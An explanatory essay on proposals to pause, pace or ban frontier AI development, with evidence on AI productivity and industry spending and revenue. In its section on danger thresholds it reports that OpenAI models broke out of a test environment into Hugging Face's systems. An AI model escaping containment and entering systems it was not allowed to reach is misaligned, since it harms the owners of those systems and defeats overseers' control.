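# Should AI Capabilities Research Be Limited, and Do Current Systems Justify the Pace of Development?

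## What is meant by limits on AI capabilities research, and who is asking for them?

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. A handful of companies do most of it at the leading edge: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), and a few others such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on this research. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and politicians have proposed pausing it, slowing it, or banning its most ambitious goal. For most of that period, the companies carried on as before. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said publicly that progress should be slower.

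Arguments over such limits often combine two questions. The first is whether the models are worth what companies spend on them. The second is whether companies can make models more capable at this speed without losing control of them or giving dangerous abilities to people who will misuse them. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because a technology can be dangerous whether or not it makes money for investors.

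### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, which can be thought of as a very long list of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The numbers start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run large amounts of text and other data through the network. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and a training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. In the second stage, developers train the network on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its output, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. This turns it into an assistant, or into an agent, which is a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The company then tests the model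 and decides whether to release it. It can offer a chat service, sell access to other firms, or publish the numbers themselves, though it cannot withdraw the model after publishing them.

To build a better model, a developer needs more data, more compute (the processing power for training, running and experimenting with models) or better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work into engineering (writing the code and overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next).

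Any limit has to apply to some part of this process. Compute is the obvious choice because it needs chips, buildings and electricity, while an algorithmic idea can be written in a notebook. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, proposed a limit of this kind. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power and suggested a pause on runs above some threshold. The proxy gets worse as algorithms improve, since the same threshold then allows increasingly powerful models. Rules on release, meanwhile, don't cover a model that a company keeps to itself and uses to build the next one.

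Safety research aims to make AI models do what people intend and to prevent harm from them. Much of it concerns alignment, the match between an AI system's aims and what its developers and users intend. Plenty of work is both safety and capabilities research, but some cases are easy to classify. A training method that makes a model better at mathematics is capabilities research, and a tool for detecting when a model deceives its users is safety research.

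Take a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise models more able than themselves. The researchers measured success as a share of a gap:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a strong model that reached 70% under weak supervision would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed and ran their own experiments, recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had picked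 the problem and written the scoring rubric.

That project is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. It addresses a central safety problem, but a method that brings a strong model close to its full ability despite poor teaching also gets more out of strong models, and a developer could use it for that purpose. The agents are dual-purpose too, since a company can use them on any research question with a clear score. A law against "capabilities research" would require an official to rule on every project like this one, which is a good reason why most proposals target something easier to identify, such as a large training run or a model with a particular ability.

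### Pause, pacing, threshold, ban

A pause is a temporary halt to making frontier models more capable, and it need not restrict anything else. Staff at the Future of Life Institute stressed that their version would not restrict other AI research or products already on the market, and would apply to a very small pool of developers.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the definition that most people now have in mind. Under this definition, pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Pacing is easier to agree to than a pause but harder to define, because anyone can tell whether a company has stopped training,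 while deciding whether it is training slowly enough requires a measure of speed and a judgment about what is adequate.

Under a limit with a danger threshold, a company or a legislature names in advance an ability or an event at which work must stop until protections catch up. OpenAI has promised to stop development if a model reaches "critical", the top risk tier in its safety policy, and to resume only once it has stronger controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This kind of limit is attractive because nobody gives anything up until the danger is real, but it is hard to decide when that has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing code and models. Several outside experts thought that this may have met the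 definition of critical, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did when Nolan wrote.

The last kind is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a ban has no end date, though it can have conditions for lifting it, and it allows narrower tools in medicine, energy or education. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who supports one, denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. In form, it does work like a very high danger threshold, with the burden of proof on the developer. It has the same weakness as other thresholds, because developers cannot be sure before a training run how capable the result will be.

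### From the 2023 letter to the calls of September 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audits. The signers also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm. They described the pause as "a stepping back from the dangerous race" to ever larger models, not a halt to all AI work.

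About 31,800 people eventually signed the letter, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that Musk was the only leader of a big AI company who supported it. The labs did not pause. Amodei still thinks they were right not to, because people could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of 2023.

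The next large appeal had no time limit and targeted more advanced AI. The same institute launched it as a one-sentence declaration on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Both conditions are vague and, intentionally or not, give scientists and the public, rather than a regulator, a veto over lifting the ban.

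The mix of signatories was unusual enough to make news. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute has since reported about 134,000 signatures on its website, including those of members of the public.

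The institute released a US poll with the statement. In the poll, 64% of respondents held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The 5% figure does not support the claim that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, drew from it, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because someone can want AI regulated and still want the race. The 64% figure is the relevant one for a ban, but it comes from a poll that a campaigning organisation released to promote its campaign.

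AI companies' own turn toward limits began with an essay by Favaro and Clark on Anthropic's site, which Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* dates to 4 June 2026. Favaro and Clark write that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, and they think an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing. News reports have since described the essay as a call to slow or suspend development, which goes further than what they wrote. Their conditions are that several well-resourced labs, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The parties would also need to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges. Anthropic expected that it would slow or pause if systems for checking existed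 and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it did not promise to slow down alone.

On 28 July, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of the rival companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country could risk slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the letter as "not a call to stop".

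akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier*. That copy has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. They include 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. A day later, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, put the total at 1,224 and noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

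Andrew Trask compared the signatures with LinkedIn headcounts and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Those are small shares, but the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and a far larger share of the best-known employees signed. The signers also disagreed about what they were preparing for. In comments that thezvi collected, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, and only wanted a plan for one. Another colleague, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the text was softpedaling.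 The letter is good evidence that senior people at competing companies wanted a way to slow development, but it is weak evidence of how many would have used it in July.

In early September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws used a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026) to call on all frontier labs to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years pretraining models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

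Amodei published his essay four days later. The July signers had wanted the means to slow down, but he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", citing AI's growing part in its own development and the Hugging Face incident. Musk replied that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) also names Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, as a supporter. Agreeing on social media does not bind anyone, however. The firm commitment that weekend was Anthropic's, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said he would commit to something similar. This would allow outside inspection, but nobody specified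 how fast development should go.

President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Within days the technology industry had split over the idea of a slowdown.

### Who holds which view

Whether people think AI is overrated or powerful does not reliably predict whether they oppose it or want more of it.

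Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, doubts the technology and wants it slowed. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that about half a trillion dollars had gone into a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed. In November 2026, he suggested on his blog, *Marcus on AI*, that the generative AI bubble may finally have popped (Marcus, 2026). In June, Marcus (2026) had written that slowing down "is a choice" and that tremendous harm would follow if the frontier labs kept refusing to do it. These views are compatible because a system can be too unreliable to earn back its cost and still do damage when people connect it to banks and power grids. The Future of Life Institute gave much the same answer in 2023 to readers who thought human-level AI was hype, citing a drug-discovery model that researchers had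 repurposed to generate biochemical weapons.

Yann LeCun agrees with the first half of that view but rejects the second. LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, holds that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, "are not a path to superintelligence or even human-level intelligence" (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). He told Fortune (2026) that everyone in Silicon Valley is "digging the same trench". But he has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026). He objects to where the money is going, and has founded a company to pursue a different kind of AI, so he does not seem to be asking for less capabilities research.

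Others take the prospect of AI that builds better AI seriously but still oppose a slowdown. Jeremy Howard, a researcher who teaches AI to programmers, wrote in June 2026 that the world should not try to slow this self-improvement but "open it up and democratize it as much as possible", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. He worries about one company pulling ahead of everybody else, and a slowdown that the leading companies manage among themselves could make that worse.

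Amodei changed his position on slowing AI within a year. He has never doubted that the work is worth funding, because he expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was asking for a slowdown, although he had a plan for working on that problem and not yet a solution.

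Defending the present pace therefore means arguing both that it is worth the money and that it is safe enough. A critic needs only one objection, waste or danger, but has to be careful about using both, because evidence that current systems are more capable tends to weaken the complaint about waste while giving more reason to fear a system that does the wrong thing.

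## How much do current AI systems help the people who use them?

The complaint about waste rests on the claim that AI models do little for the people who pay for them. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what one measures. AI often saves a worker a large share of the time on a single task, but the gain across a whole firm is usually much smaller, and economists still disagree about whether national statistics show any gain. The evidence also becomes outdated quickly, because most published trials tested models that companies have since replaced.

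### Single tasks

The best-known studies tested language models that are now several generations old. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. The half with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed about 5,200 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Novices gained much more, and the most experienced agents gained little.

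Programmers have had more mixed results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues report a randomized trial with 96 Google engineers, in which three AI features significantly shortened a complex task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, later found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). In its trial, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, from well-known software projects they regularly worked on. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had sped them up.

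Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who came back from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4% faster. The margins of error for both estimates include no effect (from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group, and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second). METR (2026) also considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand, and one said he avoided any task that would take him two hours with AI but twenty without it. A lower pay rate, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably kept others away.

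These refusals mean that the trial probably missed the people and tasks with the most to gain, so the true speedup is likely larger than the estimate, though no one knows by how much. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, workers thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. An increase is plausible, but there is good reason to distrust its reported size, since developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

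### Screening and teaching

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI caught 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no more false alarms (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer (January 2026).

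So AI found more cancers and saved doctors time. This supports using AI in hospitals, but it only weakly supports the present pace of frontier development, because the program only reads mammograms. Even the proposed ban on superintelligence would not apply to it.

Three 2026 trials of AI tutors had conflicting results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, by Google DeepMind (2026), found that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and is more than a year of typical progress there. The strongest students gained most. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low (2026), found small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools from the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor. However, students seldom opened the tutor, and Khan Academy had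 produced similar gains without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues (2026), compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

A plausible explanation is that an AI tutor helps when a teacher runs the session and does harm when students can use it to skip the work. The trials cannot prove this because they differed in too many other ways, including the country, the students' ages and the product. Google was also evaluating its own tutor in the Sierra Leone trial. Whatever the explanation, a model's ability to solve exercises is not enough to ensure that students learn from it.

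### Whole projects

Agents are meant to do whole jobs, whereas assistants speed up parts of them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do this, using 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's.

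In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3% in November 2026, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed on about 21%.

An agent's pass rate is worth more to a client when finding the failures costs less. A client with a $200 project might try the agent first and hire a freelancer if the agent's work is no good. This saves money only if running the agent and checking its work cost less than the pass rate times $200, which was $5 in October 2025 and is about $83 now. Trying the agent first was hardly worthwhile a year ago but now often makes sense.

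The test leaves out much of what freelancers and employees do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded teamwork and work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. Every project comes with a finished brief, so the agent never has to find out what the client wants or revise a draft after complaints. No one depends on the result, either. An agent that successfully completes 41% of these projects cannot do 41% of a designer's job, and it may be impossible to predict which projects it will complete successfully.

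### From faster workers to more productive firms

Software is a good place to trace whether productivity gains reach customers, because programming tools record every step. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) summarises research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

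*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI with firms that had not yet started. Adopters' coding became more productive, but their output rose by less. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a second programmer checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

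Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours of work, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the total falls to 80 hours and the team can ship 25% more in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 60 hours would remain. If AI doubles the writing speed but reviewers need ten extra hours to deal with its code, the total falls only to 90 hours.

AI seems to save office workers a little time, but the benefit is hard to measure. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to payroll records. Sumi (2026) recounts in *The real ROI of AI for knowledge work* that AI saved its users about 2.8% of their hours but had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. The saved time can still be valuable, since a worker who finishes early may do the next task better or take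 a break, but payroll data will not show those benefits.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of managers, put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, while US executives expected 2.25%.

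The 89% figure is weaker evidence that AI is useless than it seems. Sales per employee move by several percent in an ordinary year for other reasons, so an executive could easily miss a 1% gain from AI. The executives who used AI averaged only an hour and a half of use a week. The responses were also collected between November 2025 and January 2026, soon after the best agent had scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The survey does rule out that AI had already transformed the typical firm by then.

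Research from autumn 2026 has not overturned that. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* reports that this is still true of British firms. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that AI adoption is associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and business process automation. But Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that were already more productive adopt AI more often, which may explain some of the association. Colajanni's method controls for lasting differences of that kind, but not for a change, such as new management, that brings in AI and higher productivity at the same time.

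The largest gains in the recent literature come from very small businesses. A Chinese e-commerce platform built an AI system into its sellers' software in 2024. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, matched sellers who used it with similar ones who did not, and found that it raised monthly sales by 51.6% among firms with yearly sales below 5 million yuan. The smallest sellers had the largest proportional gains. Staff spent less time on each order, and the markets grew, so the gain did not come only from other sellers. These businesses had little bureaucracy to hold back the gain, and the platform had fitted AI into their business for them.

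### The national figures

US productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But quarterly figures vary widely, and growth over the full year was 2.4%. That is close to the averages of 2.3% a year since late 2019 and 2.2% since 1947, though higher than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

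Economists disagree about whether national productivity data show gains from AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he keeps updating, at first saw no sign of AI in the data, but after a large upward revision he wrote in March 2026 that signs of AI gains were appearing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, judge that AI's effect on national productivity is still small and that most of the recent pickup began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* also calls the current data too limited to credit AI.

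The pickup in productivity growth is also narrow. Economists at the Kansas City Fed ranked industries by their contribution to productivity growth since 2022 and added up the contributions, starting with the lowest. The total became positive only after they had included industries making up about 64% of the economy. Much of the gain came from parts of information services and professional services for businesses. These are the first places to look for an effect of AI, but productivity in a few industries can also rise for unrelated reasons.

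Syverson (2026) compared each sector's AI adoption in 2025 with the change in its contribution to productivity growth. Sectors that had adopted more AI improved more, but he could not rule out that this was due to chance.

National data could easily miss a modest benefit. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put productivity growth over the year at 2.1%, and a month later the figure was revised to 2.4%. That 0.3-point revision is several times the yearly effect one prominent economist expects from AI.

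### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist is Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, who worked upward from tasks in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated what AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists usually measure technical progress this way, because output per hour can also rise just because firms have bought more machines. The formula is short:

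productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks worth 10% of the economy become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses newer estimates of these two factors, the share of the economy affected and the reduction in cost.

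Both of Acemoglu's inputs are themselves products. He estimated that AI could help with tasks worth about 20% of the economy, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years. That gives 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of tasks. For the saving, he took a 27% reduction in labour costs from the writing and customer-support experiments. Labour makes up only 53.5% of the cost of the work, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. Then:

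4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain over ten years works out to about 0.07 percentage points a year. He suspected that the estimate was too high because the experiments behind it had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he lowered it to under 0.53%. In a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, a 0.66% gain would still be worth about $200 billion a year once fully realized.

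MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares these inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in 2024. It also compares them with three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September.

| Forecast | Share of tasks affected | Cost saving on those tasks | Productivity gain |
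|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% × 23% = 4.6% | 27% × 53.5% = 14.4% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% × 50% = 30% | 40% × 57% = 22.8% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek, modest | 20% × 20% = 4% | 30% × 60% = 18% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek, substantial | 30% × 40% = 12% | 45% × 60% = 27% | 3.1% in six years |
| Korinek, extreme | 50% × 60% = 30% | 80% × 60% = 48% | 13.4% in six years |

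The gains in the last three rows come from a fuller model, so they differ a little from the product of the inputs. Korinek and colleagues also measure savings on a logarithmic scale, where 80% means costs fall by about 55%.

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, mostly because they expect firms to use AI for a larger share of the economy's work. The estimates differ much less in how much firms save each time they use it. Combining Aghion and Bunel's share of tasks with Acemoglu's cost saving gives a gain of 4.3% (30% × 14.4%), while combining Acemoglu's share with their cost saving gives about 1% (4.6% × 22.8%).

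Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks AI will affect now looks low. He made it before agents could finish whole projects, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that the range of work AI can do is growing fast. His estimate of the cost savings is harder to fault, given the code-review bottleneck and the 2.8% of hours saved in Denmark. The executives' forecast of a 1.4% gain over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. That is near the substantial scenario and about seven times Acemoglu's rate, but the comparison is rough because the forecast is for sales per employee.

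The formula also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. It leaves out any new drug and AI's recent results in mathematics, which many defenders of the spending care about most.

### Late gains or no gains

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the customer-support study, wrote *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson to explain why national data might show no gains from a general-purpose technology. Such a technology, like electricity or computing, is useful nearly everywhere, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Firms have to reorganise around it before it brings gains, and statisticians mostly do not count that reorganisation as output.

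A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. It assigns five of them to redesign its processes around AI. Output falls to 95 units for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the firm is building something valuable. When the redesign is done and all 100 workers are back, they make 110 units, and measured productivity jumps. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, in the shape of a J.

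Productivity gains from new technologies have been delayed before. Many factories first adopted electricity by replacing the steam engine with one big motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, applies this argument to AI and expects no change in the trend until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it.

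The argument that the gains are late would apply equally well to a technology that never produces any. People remember electricity and computers because those technologies did produce gains. Without some test or deadline, people can use the argument to excuse any result.

Future data could help show whether the gains are late or not coming. If they are late, they should grow with the time since a firm adopted AI, and firms that reorganise should pull ahead of firms that only buy subscriptions. Syverson's link between adoption and productivity should get stronger as more years of data come in. Total factor productivity should rise too. It is a better test than output, which a boom in data centres can lift for a while even if nobody finds the AI inside them useful. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) published a guide to indicators of whether AI's effects remain limited to investment or are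 reaching jobs and national productivity. If no gains are coming, use of AI will keep spreading while firms that have relied on it for years do no better than the rest. The executives' three-year forecast runs out around the end of 2028, which gives a rough deadline for the gains to appear.

So far the evidence leans toward the gains being delayed. Chen and Stratton found a specific obstacle that firms can work on, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang expect better AI to relieve such bottlenecks itself. The Chinese sellers, whose platform had done the reorganising for them, saw large gains within about two years. But those sellers were all on one platform, and Syverson's result may still be noise.

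Whether to limit capabilities research depends partly on the cause of the delay. If firms mainly need time to reorganise, they can get much of the benefit from existing models and would lose little from slower progress at the frontier. If the models are still too unreliable, firms will need better ones to get the benefit. Both explanations seem partly true. The Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% only with better models, while the Chinese sellers got their gains from a system that a platform introduced in 2024.

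## Is the money spent on AI out of proportion to what it returns?

If AI's productivity gains are only late, someone has to pay for the equipment until they arrive. Most of the money so far has come from four companies with huge data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. They expect their capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, to total $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That total comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an investor's running tally of what the companies tell shareholders. According to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, the total is nearly three times the level of two years ago.

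OpenAI and Anthropic together sold about $27 billion of AI services in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. The gap between that and the $720 billion in spending means that the equipment's buyers are counting on a great deal of growth. It doesn't prove that the spending is foolish, because equipment earns money over several years and many other companies sell AI too.

### What the companies spend and earn

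The four big spenders used to pay for their data centres out of profits, with plenty to spare. But their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect significantly more capital spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them that year.

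Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for compute. Excluding share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it made a profit of 15% of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that is an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that lenders can exchange for shares, and when those shares rose in value, it had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid no cash.

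OpenAI is in a weaker position. In one quarter it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of sales, down from $2.50 the previous quarter, although the loss still grew in dollars.

OpenAI's revenue figures also caused confusion. In October it put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Many people took this as a sign that AI companies had exaggerated their prospects, but Axios later reported that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full. OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of these sales, while Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners in full.

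The largest figures are for the companies' commitments to future spending. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

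Anthropic can easily afford the first year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and in November it raised another $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The rest of the $895.4 billion equals about twelve years of sales at the present rate, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly to pay it. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so investors do not yet have a comparable public prospectus setting out its commitments.

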